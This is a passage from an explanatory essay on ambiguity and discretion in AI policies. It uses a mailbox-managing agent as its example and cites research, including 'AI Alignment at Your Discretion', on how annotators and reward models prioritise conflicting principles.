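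To catch such problems, the developer can also ask annotators whether they think the rule is right. If four of the ten still think the agent shouldn't have to ask before deleting the mail, the clause has resolved the ambiguity but not the difference in values.

The clause, like an adjudicator's ruling, is a choice of values. The old wording left the same choice to whichever annotators happened to see the case, so this isn't a reason to keep that wording, but users should be able to challenge the clause. He and his colleagues note that public lawmaking has elections, judicial review and published records, while the writing of AI principles has few comparable safeguards.

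### When discretion is intended

Some flexibility in a policy is useful because its author can't foresee every case. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* quotes Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, who argued that the rule of law requires "a measure of discretion". A policy with a rule for every kind of file and folder would be long, and annotators would struggle to remember it.

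There is less support here for the common political argument that ambiguity helps people with different views agree on a text. In four online discussions of public policy, Dong and colleagues found no reliable tendency for more ambiguous proposals to attract support from both sides. In a separate experiment, more ambiguous statements received fewer "strongly agree" ratings, with little change in opposition. Neither study involved people negotiating a policy for an AI system, but the results give a developer little reason to expect vague wording to satisfy both the six annotators and the four.

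Training also has to preserve the way annotators use discretion. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* examines this with 21 principles and pairs of responses, using GPT-4o to judge which response each principle favours. Principles conflicted in roughly 15% to 20% of pairs, and the annotators' choices in those pairs show which principles they prioritised.

When a user complains of tiredness and poor concentration, an annotator who prioritizes referral to experts will prefer sending the user to a doctor, while one who wants to reduce anxiety may prefer reassurance. On HH-RLHF, two reward models trained on annotators' choices ranked 14% and 21% of pairs of principles differently from the annotators. For the chatbots trained with those reward models, the figures were 71% and 44%, slightly higher than before that training. A developer can't assume that an agent will exercise discretion as its annotators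 did.

In the same dataset, annotators chose against the principles in 28.9% of the pairs where at least one principle favoured one response and none of the principles conflicted. The paper calls these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Nobody had given the annotators those 21 principles, and GPT-4o may have misjudged which response some of them favoured. Annotators can depart from a policy only if they have access to it and its meaning is clear.

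If the developer wants the agent to use discretion, the policy should grant it explicitly and set its limits. A policy for an agent that manages a mailbox could let it choose whether to ask before archiving messages but require it to ask before permanently deleting them. The policy could also let each team set a stricter rule. Annotators would then mark both asking and acting as compliant for archiving, and the developer could separately collect data on which they prefer.
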